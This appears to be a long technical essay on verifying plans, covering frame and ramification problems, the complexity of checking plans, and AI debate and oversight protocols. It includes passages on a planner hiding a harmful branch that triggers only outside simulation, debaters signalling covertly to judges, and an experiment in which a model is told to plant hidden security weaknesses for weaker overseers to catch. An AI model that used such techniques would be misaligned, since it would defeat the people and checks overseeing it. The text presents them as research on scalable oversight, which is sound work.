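Under a successor-state axiom, a fact F is true after an action exactly when the action makes it true, or F was already true and the action doesn't make it false. In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was setting off a bomb next to it, or if it was already broken and the action wasn't repairing it. It follows that talking on the phone breaks nothing, so no one has to write that down. A hundred facts and a hundred actions need one of these axioms per fact and one precondition axiom per action, for a total of 200 instead of 20,000,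 not counting trivial axioms stating that actions with different names are different.

The axioms also handle the Yale shooting problem. If only loading makes the gun loaded, and only unloading or firing makes it unloaded, then waiting leaves it loaded, and ordinary deduction shows that the shot kills the person. Planners can check a goal by working backwards through the steps, which Reiter called regression. They replace a claim about the state after the last step with the claim that must have held before that step, and repeat this until the claim is only about the starting situation. For example, a question about the hospital on Sunday night becomes a question about the hospital on Thursday, when the review takes place.

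Soutchanski calls step 2 the causal completeness assumption. Suppose the planners do remember the pharmacy, and write that pharmacists can sign in after an action if it restarts the login service, or if they could sign in before and it doesn't shut the service down. Erasing the old system does neither of these things under the planners' rule, so regression reduces "pharmacists can sign in on Sunday night" to "pharmacists can sign in on Thursday", which is true. Every inference in this proof is valid, but the conclusion is false because the rule omits that erasing the old system also stops pharmacists from signing in.

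A false conclusion still requires a false premise or an invalid inference. Here the false premise is the axiom about signing in, which omits a cause. This is harder to recognise than a false frame axiom would have been. The frame axiom "Erasing the old system leaves the pharmacy's logins working" names both the step and the fact, so a reader can ask whether it is true. The successor-state axiom implies the same thing without mentioning the erasure. Reiter's method needs 19,800 fewer axioms because leaving an action out of an axiom counts as a claim that the action doesn't change that fact, so a reviewer has to check what each axiom omits as well as what it states.

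### Effects of effects

When a technician erases the machines that run the login service, the service stops and the pharmacists lose access. The ramification problem is how to describe an action without listing all such indirect effects. The name goes back to a doctoral thesis by Finger, although Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, notes that the thesis was about using a goal's logical consequences to narrow the search for a plan. Thielscher uses the example of a switch that turns off a lamp to show how far effects can spread. Someone in the dark room walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm.

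A planner could try to list every effect under the action that sets it off. Thielscher describes a switch shared by n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. A full description of the shared switch takes 2^(n+1) separate rules, or 2,048 for ten circuits, because the other ten switches can be in any combination. A login service shared by ten departments has the same structure if each department has its own connection to it, which may be up or down.

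The usual alternative is a state constraint, a sentence that must be true in every possible state. For a circuit with two switches and one bulb, the constraint is that the bulb is on exactly when both switches are on. Suppose the second switch is on and somebody turns on the first. The bulb is still off, so the constraint is false and something else has to change. The constraint would become true again if the bulb lit up or if the second switch turned off. Each repair changes one further fact, so a rule that prefers the smallest change doesn't determine which one will happen.

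*A Preliminary Study on Reasoning About Causes* traces the difficulty to contraposition in classical implication. "If both switches are on, the bulb is on" also means "if the first switch is on and the bulb is off, the second switch is off." An electrician who sees the first switch on and the bulb off can use the second sentence to infer that the second switch is off, but not to predict what will happen when someone turns on the first switch.

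Several researchers therefore replaced implication with one-way statements about causes. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin, 1995) added a predicate "Caused" to the situation calculus. Thielscher used rules such as "turning on the first switch causes the bulb to light, if the second switch is on". His method computes an action's direct effects, then applies the rules one at a time until every constraint holds again.

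The method also records what has just changed, because the current state alone doesn't always determine what happens next. Suppose two switches are joined by a spring so that they can't both stay on. Turning on either one while the other is on produces, for an instant, a state in which both are on, and then the switch that was on before flips off. Someone reviewing a plan from descriptions of states would therefore need to know which switch was just turned on to predict which one will flip off.

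Two causal rules would be enough to block the false proof about Sunday night at the hospital. The first is that erasing the old machines causes the login service to stop. The second is that the service stopping causes pharmacists to lose access if the pharmacy has no other way to sign in. Thielscher's method can generate causal rules automatically from the constraints, but somebody must first supply information about which facts can influence which, and the hospital's planners lacked that information.

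Lin and Reiter (1994), in *State Constraints Revisited*, argued that some constraints prevent an action instead of adding to its effects. Suppose that only one pharmacist can be signed in to a drug cabinet at a time. When a second pharmacist tries to sign in, the login service may sign the first one out or refuse the second. The constraint is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the software can tell which will happen.

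### Things that could stop a step

Suppose the planners learn about the pharmacy and add a step before the erasure, in which a technician moves the pharmacy's logins to the new system. They now have to write down that this step requires the pharmacy's program to accept the new login service and the pharmacists' accounts to exist on that service. Even then, the step could fail because a security certificate has expired, the two machines' clocks disagree, or the only person with the administrator's password is ill.

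McCarthy and Hayes made a similar list of what could go wrong with their phone call. The page with the number may be missing, somebody may have inked the number out, the caller may be blind, the phone company may have printed the wrong number, or the friend may suddenly be incapacitated. They could have added a condition to exclude each of these, but the qualification problem is that "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish".

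It limits what a list of preconditions can prove. If each condition on the list is necessary, a reviewer who finds a false one knows that the step will fail, but finding them all true doesn't prove that it will succeed. Soutchanski's lecture avoids this by ignoring the "minor" qualifications and assuming that the planner has stated all the others, which turns "only if" into "if and only if". McCarthy and Hayes settled for a weaker conclusion. In their example, calling someone who is at home normally leads to a conversation, so it probably will this time, unless a statement such as "the phone system is out of order" is on record. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

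They had also considered attaching a probability to every statement. One of their objections was that people don't ordinarily have the information needed to choose the numbers. This objection also applies to prover-estimator debate if the claim is that a plan will work. Bob would have to estimate how likely the transfer of the pharmacy's logins is to fail, including for reasons that neither player has thought of.

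### Further premises, further goals and used-up premises

Reiter's proofs are monotonic, like all proofs in classical logic, so a judge who has checked a lemma once can use it again anywhere. Inserting a step into the plan doesn't contradict the lemmas already proved, because each is about a particular history. But everything after the new step needs a fresh proof, because the plan now passes through different situations.

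This guarantee does not hold for default reasoning about persistence or preconditions. A judge could correctly accept "Pharmacists can sign in on Sunday, because nothing suggests otherwise" on Thursday, then correctly reject it on Friday after learning where the login service runs. The verdict on such a leaf depends on what else the judge has heard, so four people who each check one leaf may reach different verdicts from one person who has heard everything.

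New goals can overturn a plan even when no facts change. In the 1960s the philosopher Anthony Kenny developed a separate logic for practical inference. In one of his examples, a traveller has to be in London at 4.15, knows that the 2.30 train arrives then, and concludes that he will take the 2.30. This is invalid as a deduction, since another train might do as well. Kenny's rules preserve satisfactoriness instead of truth, so they never lead from a plan that would satisfy the stated goals to one that wouldn't. But if the traveller also wants to work on the way, and the 2.30 is always crowded, he can no longer draw the same conclusion, though every earlier premise is still true.

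The hospital's goals were to move the records and free the old machines. A reviewer who knew all about the login service might still approve the erasure if nobody had listed "the pharmacy keeps dispensing drugs" as a goal. Kenny saw that a complete list of everything a person wants would prevent such surprises, but doubted that anybody could write one specific enough to act on.

Girard's linear logic treats a premise as a resource that a proof uses up. Suppose the hospital has one spare server, which could run either the pharmacy's logins or the laboratory's results system. In classical logic, "there is a spare server" implies that the pharmacy can keep working and also that the laboratory can, so both can. Two reviewers who used classical logic and each checked one department would both approve the plan, and the hospital would be one server short at the weekend. In linear logic, a proof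 that both departments can keep working needs two spare servers. An exclamation mark in front of a premise makes it reusable, so a proof can still use a theorem of arithmetic as many times as it needs.

Thielscher's STRIPS-style rules for direct effects treat a state in much the same way. An action uses up some facts, supplies others and leaves the rest unchanged. Persistence therefore takes almost no extra work, but the rules must leave nothing out, and the same is true of Reiter's axioms.

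### What the formal solutions leave to the reviewer

By 2009, several solutions to the technical frame problem were adequate for research on logic-based AI, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Soutchanski explains that Reiter's "sometimes" limits the basic method to simple, instantaneous actions that happen one at a time and whose outcomes are certain, with no constraints that create hidden effects. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, adds that successor-state axioms solve the problem of representing persistence but not the problem of inferring it. A program that uses them has to carry each unchanged fact through each step, which takes 500 small inferences for 100 facts and the hospital's original five steps. Computers can do that easily, and a debate would need to examine only the inference that the players dispute.

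*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes this technical problem from the philosophical problem of how anyone knows what is relevant to a decision. In a 1984 essay, Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room, with a time bomb on the same wagon. The robot knows this, but it pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is still ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones.

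Reiter's axioms are short because any one action is assumed to affect few facts. Jerry Fodor objected to that assumption. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so switching on the refrigerator changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Nobody would put fridgeons in a planning system, but logic alone gives no reason to leave them out. People choose which facts to describe based on their existing sense of what matters. The hospital's planners chose facts about records and wards, and nothing in their table would lead a reviewer to think about the pharmacy.

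So the formal work supports the view that a plan is an argument, provided the reviewer accepts a set of axioms. Whether the plan reaches its goal is then a question of proof, and the debate protocols for long proofs apply. The reviewer still has to assume that the axioms describe the relevant facts and list every cause that could change them, including the actions of people outside the plan, and that the lists of preconditions and goals are complete.

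These are all claims that there is nothing else to consider. In a debate, Bob can refute one with a single example, such as the pharmacy's logins, which run on the old machines. If he offers no example, the judge learns only that Bob doesn't know of one. In an obfuscated argument, Bob at least knows there is a flaw somewhere. Here, if Bob has read the same documents as Alice, he may never have heard of the login service.

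## Formal theory: checking plans that branch

The hospital's plan so far is a fixed list of five steps. The planners could instead leave some decisions until the weekend. For example, a technician could compare the two systems on Sunday, erase the old one if the new one holds every record, and copy the missing records first if it doesn't. This is a contingent plan, in which the next step depends on what people observe. A policy is more general and assigns an action to every state that could come up, or to every history of observations.

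### A page of text and a million histories

Suppose the hospital has twenty wards, and the plan has one line for each: if the ward reports a problem with the new system, it goes back to paper forms until Monday. Twenty yes-or-no reports can turn out in 2^20 ways, so this one page covers 1,048,576 possible histories. If the hospital has only enough clerks to support six wards on paper, the plan fails in any history where seven or more wards report problems. A reviewer who reads all twenty lines could miss this, because no single line is wrong.

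A reviewer who notices that only the number of wards on paper matters can check 21 cases instead of a million. That shortcut depends on many histories leading to states that are the same for the clerks. A plan's text does not guarantee that such a shortcut exists or that the reviewer will see it.

A plan's text may not even show which actions will follow. Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, studied plans that branch on what the person carrying them out knows. In their example, a machine has three components, and the plan repeats the same two instructions for each: test the component unless you already know whether it works, then repair it if you know it is broken. The technician knows at the start that component 1 works only if 2 and 3 both work, and that 2 and 3 don't both work. Component 1 must therefore be broken, so the technician repairs it without a test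 and then tests component 2. If component 2 works, component 3 must be broken and needs no test either. If component 2 is broken, component 3 could be in either condition, so the technician repairs 2 and tests 3. A reader has to make all these deductions to find out which actions the six instructions lead to.

Lang and Zanuttini proved that such a plan can be exponentially shorter than any plan for the same problem that branches only on the latest observation. The gap can be much larger when plans contain loops. They describe a program with loops whose length grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose only possible run takes 2^(2^n) − 1 steps, or more than four billion when n = 5.

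### How the cost of checking grows

The easiest plan to check is a fixed sequence of actions whose effects are certain, starting from a known state. The reviewer goes through the plan once, checking each action's preconditions and updating the state, then checks whether the goal holds at the end. The problem of checking such a plan is in the class P.

Checking gets harder when the starting state is unknown and the plan has no branches, because the same sequence must work from every possible start. Researchers call this a conformant plan. Fang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning*, use the example of a robot that has to reach the centre of a five-by-five grid without knowing where it starts. Moving left four times and up four times brings it to the same corner from any square, because the walls stop it. Moving right twice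 and down twice then takes it to the centre. A reviewer can simulate all 25 starts, but with thirty unknown yes-or-no facts there would be over a billion. A single start from which the plan fails is enough to refute it, and that failure is quick to check. The problem therefore belongs to co-NP, the class where a "no" has a short proof but a "yes" may not. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) notes that checking stays hard even when the plans are short.

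When actions have chance outcomes, the reviewer usually wants to know whether the plan succeeds with more than some given probability. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that deciding this is PP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class PP. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of the true-or-false assignments to n variables satisfy a logical formula. Their proof turns that problem into a one-step plan that tosses a coin for each variable and reaches the goal if the result satisfies the formula. Splitting a plan into steps therefore doesn't always make it easier to check, since a single step can be as hard to check as a whole plan.

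Branches do not make checking harder in the worst case. Checking a branching plan without loops is also PP-complete, and *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* found the same class for small policies with access to only part of the state. But loops do, and Littman and colleagues showed that checking a plan with loops is PSPACE-complete, even if nothing is random and the plan just repeats one action until it reaches the goal. Each repetition can carry out one step of a computation, so a very short plan can perform a very long computation.

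| Plan | What the reviewer has to establish | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, known start, certain effects | One run reaches the goal | In P |
| Fixed sequence, unknown start | Every possible start leads to the goal | In co-NP |
| Sequence or branching plan with chance outcomes, no loops | The chance of success is above a threshold | PP-complete |
| Plan with loops, with or without chance | The chance of success is above a threshold | PSPACE-complete |

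Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Plans that leave the order of some steps open fall between the last two rows if the reviewer wants a guarantee for the worst order, because the number of possible orders may be huge.

The two bottom rows assume a compact description, in which a state is a combination of facts. A hundred yes-or-no facts describe about 10^30 states. When the states can be listed one by one, Littman and colleagues found that checking sequences, branching plans and looping plans falls into a class inside P, so a computer can do it in time polynomial in the length of the list. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) covers many more combinations of policy and description, for both checking and finding policies, with classes ranging from logarithmic to exponential space.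 All these results are about worst cases. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, for which good practical methods exist.

### What idealised debate could check

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can decide any problem in PSPACE, so it covers every row of the table. For a conformant plan, Bob names a starting state from which the plan fails, and the judge simulates the plan from that state. For a plan with chance outcomes, the players can split the claim by outcome instead of by step.

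Littman and colleagues' sand-castle example shows how. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat, and a quarter of the time if there isn't. The plan is to dig twice and then build, which succeeds 43.75% of the time. Suppose Alice says 50%. She must then give one figure for when the first dig works and another for when it fails, and the two must average 50%. She says 50% for both. The true figures are 50% and 37.5%, so Bob disputes the case where the first dig fails. Alice splits that case by whether the second dig works and again says 50% for both. Bob disputes the case where the second dig fails too, which leaves only building a castle without a moat. The judge sees from the action's description that this works a quarter of the time, not half, so Bob wins.

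Neither player decides how the digging turns out. If Alice overstates an average, she must overstate at least one of its branches by as much or more, so Bob can always find a branch to challenge. For the twenty wards, the debate would last twenty rounds and end in one of 1,048,576 possible histories.

So complexity class alone doesn't make most plans harder to check than the arguments debate was designed for. But Lang and Zanuttini cite a proof that checking their knowledge-based plans is EXPSPACE-hard if loops are allowed, which puts it provably outside PSPACE. A reviewer may also want to know whether any acceptable plan exists, which can be much harder than checking one. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, proved that deciding this is EXPSPACE-complete for conformant plans, partly because the shortest one can be doubly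 exponential in length. If the planner considers only plans of polynomial length, the problem is in PSPACE.

The comparison also makes debate look better than it is. Bob could win the sand-castle dispute because he could work out the true figure for each branch. In a plan with a million histories, he may know that Alice's total is too high without knowing which branch's figure is wrong, which is the obfuscated-arguments problem again.

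### Running the plan in a model

Simulation is the simplest practical method. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) used it to check language models' plans for standard planning problems. A program called VAL applied each action's effects to the current state and stopped at the first action whose precondition was false. On average, only the first 2.65 actions could be carried out, while a conventional planner's plans for the same problems averaged 8.4 actions. The models' plans reached the goal in 21.9% of cases, and in 27.5% after automatic repair.

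One of the failed plans had eight steps and was meant to rearrange three blocks. It began by lifting block *a* off block *c*, but the block on top of *c* was *b*, so the simulation ended before the first step. Swapping *a* and *b* throughout and deleting two unnecessary steps gives a correct plan. A simulator reliably finds where a plan first fails, but this gives little information about how much of the rest is sound. The success rates are for models from 2025 or earlier, but the check works the same way on a plan from a stronger model, as long as someone has written the actions and their effects in a formal language.

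When the start is unknown, a computer can check a plan without simulating each possible start separately. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) works with belief states, which are sets of all the states the world might be in. A short formula can often describe an enormous set. Each action turns one belief state into another, and the plan is correct if each action is possible in every state of the current set and every state in the final set satisfies the goal. Fang and colleagues use a related approach, in which a logic solver either finds a start from which the plan fails or proves that there is none. With this and other improvements, their planner solved 989 of 1,179 test problems, compared with 784 for the best earlier planner.

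Model checking is automatically testing whether a formal model of a system has some property. In *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) showed that finding a conformant plan is closely related to checking properties that compare several runs of a system, such as whether secret information leaks. Better tools for one problem could therefore help with the other.

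When actions have chance outcomes, a probabilistic model checker pairs every step of the plan with every state the world could be in at that step. The result is a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. The program can then work backwards from the goal to calculate the plan's chance of success. In the sand-castle problem, a builder who digs exactly twice succeeds 43.75% of the time. A builder with a branching plan, who looks after each attempt, stops digging once there is a moat, and gives up after three attempts, succeeds 46.875% of the time and digs only 1.75 times on average.

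These figures are exact, but only for the model. If digging really works a third of the time instead of half, the plan to dig twice succeeds about 39% of the time, and further computation on the original model can't reveal this. Checking a conformant plan requires no probabilities, so wrong ones can't affect the result, but it does require a complete list of possible starts and outcomes. Simulating a single run requires the listed effects to be right. All three methods miss anything left out of the description of the actions, such as the pharmacy's logins.

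### What 300 clean runs establish

If the model is too large for an exact calculation, a reviewer can run the plan many times with random outcomes and count the failures. Suppose 300 independent runs all succeed. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower for any higher rate. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The number of runs needed without a failure is roughly three divided by the rate to be ruled out, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

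The bound doesn't depend on how many histories the plan has. For the twenty wards, 300 runs cover at most 300 of more than a million histories, yet the bound is as strong as it would be for a plan with ten histories. Sampling also doesn't require access to the plan's text, so it can be used on language-model agents that leave no complete plan to read.

The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the runs. Suppose the hospital's simulator gives each ward a 5% chance of a problem, independently of the others. Seven or more wards then have problems about once in 30,000 runs, so 300 clean runs are almost certain and the conclusion is true of the simulator. Suppose the real hospital also has a 2% chance of a network fault that affects all twenty wards at once. The plan then fails at least 2% of the time, twice the rate the reviewer thought the runs had ruled out.

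A planner could exploit this deliberately. If it adds a harmful branch that opens once in 100,000 simulated runs, 300 runs have about a 0.3% chance of reaching it. If the branch instead depends on a condition that is never true in the simulator but always true on the real weekend, such as the presence of a particular patient's record, no simulated run will reach it on its own. Reviewers who can read the plan may spot the odd condition and start a simulation inside that branch, but they can't do this for every combination of twenty reports.

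One defence is to stop relying on a probability distribution for the facts that matter most. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano and colleagues, 2026) studies policies for problems in which an adversary picks the unknown starting state and only what happens afterwards is random. Such a guarantee would cover the network fault however rare it was in the simulator, provided the fault was among the possible starting states. However, the reviewer would have to reject any plan that fails badly from even one very unlikely starting state, which would rule out most plans for a working hospital.

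## Formal theory: extending debate from questions to choices among actions

A judge can use a debate to choose between plans, as in the holiday example, where the choice is between Alaska and Bali. A model checker can calculate how likely a given plan is to work, but it doesn't choose one.

### One debate per action

Choosing a holiday is a single decision. For a system that acts repeatedly, such as one that operates a robot, Irving and colleagues said that training needs "one debate per action", because the system can't work out its second action until it has taken the first. After training, the system can choose its actions without debates. Irving and colleagues described this case in a few sentences and left it to future work.

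Each of these debates is a separate game that starts from the state the system has actually reached, so nobody has to predict that state. But a judge who considers one action at a time can approve a series of reasonable actions that ends badly. For example, suppose the hospital has only enough clerks to support six wards on paper, and six wards report problems, one after another. Each time, Alice proposes sending the ward back to paper, Bob can't think of anything better for that ward, and the judge agrees with Alice. When intensive care then reports a problem, no clerks are left, so the seventh debate has no good answer.

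Small risks add up in the same way. A judge who accepts any step with a 3% chance of losing a record will accept twenty such steps in a row, and together they have a 46% chance of losing at least one record.

Bob could argue in the first debate that the hospital should keep its clerks for intensive care. The players would then be debating the plan for the whole weekend, although the question mentions only one ward. Debate expands in the same way in Irving and colleagues' example of the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a move is good, but two strong players can settle it by playing out the rest of the game, and the amateur only has to count the score. The rules of Go fix what every move does, whereas the hospital's players would have to simulate the rest of the weekend, and much of what happens in a hospital is random.

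### When a debater picks the random events

The halving method for checking a simulation works only if each state determines the next. Suppose the new system has a queue of unsent records that is equally likely to grow or shrink each hour. Alice wants the judge to believe the queue will be empty by Sunday, so she describes a run in which it shrinks for 20 hours in a row. Bob can choose which half of the run to examine at each step, but he always ends at a single hour in which the queue shrank, which had a one in two chance of happening, even though the whole run had a chance of only one in 1,048,576.

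Irving and colleagues considered several replies Bob could make, but left this as an open problem. Bob could name a statistic that shows Alice's run is misleading, such as the number of hours in which the queue grew, which should be around ten. They doubted that every misleading run has such a statistic. Bob could also present a run of his own in which the queue overflows, to show that single runs can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same in response to a fair run.

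Irving and colleagues also considered fixing the random seed by putting the random numbers that decide every hour into the question. The simulation then has one correct outcome, so the halving method works and the theorem about PSPACE still holds. However, the players now have to know where those particular numbers lead. A model may have learned that such queues usually clear by Sunday, but it can't use that to predict the outcome for one list of random numbers. If the system is chaotic, a tiny difference on Friday leads to a very different result by Sunday, so a player has to run the whole simulation exactly. The theorem assumes that the players have unlimited computing power and can do this, but Irving and colleagues thought that real models probably couldn't learn to.

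### Twenty million draws

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a better answer. At a random step, Alice states the probability of an event instead of saying whether it happens, and she and Bob draw the outcome together. Each player supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the event happens if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. The result is random as long as one player picks a number at random and independently of the other, so Alice can't arrange 20 lucky hours. If she says the queue has a 90% chance of shrinking, Bob stops the debate and disputes that figure.

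The judge then samples the same event many times under the same conditions and compares the average with Alice's figure. The number of samples depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. If every probability is off by at most δ, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than K × δ. In the published protocol, d = 150K, and the judge takes 192 × d² × log 100 samples and rejects Alice's figure if it is off by 1/(4d) or more. For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600. With natural logarithms, the number of samples is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million.

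Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, so this figure is not an estimate of how many samples a real debate would need. They also checked the theorem in Lean with different constants, which they advise readers to trust when in doubt. But even a textbook bound requires about 950,000 samples to estimate a probability to within 1/600 with 99% confidence. The number of samples also grows with the square of K. For a plan with twenty steps that all have to work, K can be as high as 20, and the published formula then gives about eight billion samples.

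When the disputed step is a human judgement, the judge can at least collect samples in principle. In the review of caffeine studies, Alice might say there is a 75% probability that a person would call a certain study clearly flawed. The organisers can ask many raters and see whether about three quarters of them call it clearly flawed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues intended the same sampling to cover observations of the world. The theory assumes that every answer is independent of the others, even when the judge repeats the same question. But the hospital will find out only once whether the pharmacy's program accepts the new login service this Sunday. If Alice says 97%, Bob says 80%, and the program works, either could still be right. The hospital could count successes at other hospitals or try the change on a test machine, but those are different events, and the players can argue about how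 similar they are to Sunday's change. Forecasters handle the same problem by scoring many different predictions together.

In a further version of the protocol, Alice also proposes the plan. The procedure under debate is then to check every step of the plan, along with Alice's justification for it, and to execute the plan. Execution is harmless when the plan is to read papers about caffeine. But the hospital needs a verdict before anyone executes the plan, so the players would have to predict every result of executing it.

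The tolerance also lets Alice shade each probability slightly up or down without much effect on her chance of winning. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed that she can use this shading to signal something to the judge about an unrelated question, and that the amount of information she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for a persistent lean over many rounds, which limits the shading but doesn't eliminate it. Their result is theoretical, and the harm they model is hidden communication rather than a wrong verdict. It does show that an effect can build up over the whole series even when every report is approved separately.

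### Asking which action is better

The hospital's managers have to decide whether to start copying at six on Friday, stop entries first, or postpone the move. Every real plan has flaws, so Bob has to show that the flaw in Alice's plan is worse than the flaws in his own. If he and Alice were debating whether a proof is correct, he could win by showing one false step.

If everything the players say about lost entries and extra hours on paper is true, the judge still has to choose an action, but has no false claim to base the choice on. Irving and colleagues suggested that one player sum up all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work if the considerations simply add up, but weren't sure it would otherwise.

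The choice also depends on values. The players can predict how many hours the wards will spend on paper and how likely the hospital is to lose an allergy record, but someone still has to decide how many hours are worth a 1% lower chance of losing a record. Two well-informed judges could disagree about that. Irving and colleagues let a player argue that two options are too different to compare. A system that only answers questions can stop there, but if the hospital doesn't decide, it keeps the old system for another week.

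So doing nothing is always an option, and it has effects like any other. It is probably safe on Thursday, because the old system still works, but it may be the most dangerous option on Saturday night, when half the wards have switched over.

The verdict also depends on which options the players propose. In theory, Alice has to open with the best plan because Bob would win by naming a better one, but in practice both players may miss the best plan. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people will probably come less from computing power than from facts it has learned that they haven't. If only Alice knows that the pharmacy's logins run on the old machines, Bob can't use that fact to propose something safer.

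The rules of debate also make it hard to improve a plan. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. If someone in an ordinary meeting pointed out the gap in the hospital's records and someone else suggested stopping entries first, everyone would accept the change, but in a debate the amended plan has to wait for a new debate.

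Recent theoretical work hasn't addressed these differences. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol than prover-estimator debate, with a stronger guarantee for the same class of stable problems, but its players still argue about whether an output is correct. Researchers who apply debate to agents have mostly used looser forms of it. In *MADRA* (2025), several models label a robot's task safe or unsafe, read each other's arguments and a critic's scores, and revise their labels. They stop when they all agree, or take a majority vote if they can't. If every model makes the same mistake about a task, they will agree immediately without correcting it.

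*Adversarial Review* (2026) gives coding agents a procedure for checking both plans before execution and finished code. The agent, a reviewer and a critic of that reviewer must all agree before work continues. The reviewer and the critic both get the full context, including the project's documents and related code, which is close to the opposite of splitting a plan into leaves. They could catch a conflict between two steps that look fine separately, provided the whole plan is short enough for one model to review.

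There is little evidence about which approach works best. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. It reports that supervising individual steps has worked best in mathematics, where a step often has a verifiable answer, and that open-ended agent work often lacks such answers. The survey concludes that it is premature to rank the methods for agents in real use.

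### Limiting how often actions go wrong

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) drop the argument about each action and instead try to control how often the actions cause harm. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, repeats four steps.

1. The main agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each one is. One of them is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing.
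2. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models or simple checks, also score every action. An action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from the baseline's.
3. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.
4. It observes a loss between 0 and 1, then changes λ by η × (loss − α), where α is the loss rate that people have chosen to accept and η is a step size.

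A higher λ makes the system more cautious. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss up to step t is at most α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1), where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value at which the system always chooses the baseline. The second term shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the long-run average loss is at most α. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The theorem requires the method to be "eventually safe", meaning that enough caution eliminates the losses. Overman and Bayati guarantee this by assuming that the baseline never causes a loss in any state and that every other action has a penalty above zero. If the overseers score a harmful action exactly as they score the baseline, its penalty is zero, and no value of λ will stop it.

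The first assumption excludes the hospital's trouble with its clerks. Once six wards are on paper and intensive care reports a problem, doing nothing also causes harm. The system could move step by step into a state with no safe baseline, where the theorem would no longer apply.

The guarantee also concerns a rate, which matters a great deal if a single mistake is serious. Suppose an AI system looks after hundreds of old machines, and each night it either erases one or leaves it alone. It scores erasing at 0.9 and waiting at 0.4, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 0.25 in total, so the system waits only if λ is at least 0.5/0.25 = 2. Suppose also that every erasure destroys something important, α is 5% and η is 0.3. Each loss then raises λ by 0.285, and each safe night lowers it by 0.015. If λ starts at 0, the system erases eight machines before it first waits. If λ starts at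 2, it waits the first night and erases a machine on the second. Either way, it goes on to erase about one machine in twenty, which is the rate the target allows.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. They also show that if losses become known up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/(t + 1). For a system that acts once a night, a 60-night delay adds about 16 percentage points to the bound after a year. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* similarly claims in its summary that debate combined with continued training is sufficient only in low-stakes settings.

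The researchers tested the method on 300 software repair tasks. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, one each at high, medium and low effort. On average, they told it to hide a security weakness in the high-effort patch in half of the tasks. Ten overseers, all copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patches and four random files from the project. The low-effort patch served as the baseline.

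| Method | Patches chosen that contained a planted weakness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system met its targets, but this isn't strong evidence that the overseers could recognise bad patches. Choosing the high-effort patch at random for 9% of tasks and the low-effort one otherwise would also have let through a weakness in about 5% of tasks and solved about 13.5%. The system's advantage was only two or three tasks out of 300, although it found the right level of caution without knowing in advance how common weaknesses were. It was also told after every choice whether the patch contained a weakness, which a real user often wouldn't know.

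The repair tasks were independent of each other, but Overman and Bayati also tried text adventure games, where earlier choices affect later ones. With a target of 10%, the rate of avoidable ethical violations in one game was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. These games have no option to do nothing, so the system counted only violations beyond those of the available action with the fewest.

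### Deciding when to ask

An earlier paper, *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), studied when a person should review an action at all. At each state, an agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), and a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately gave the human no way to stop an agent that plays, so that they could study what would make an agent willing to defer.

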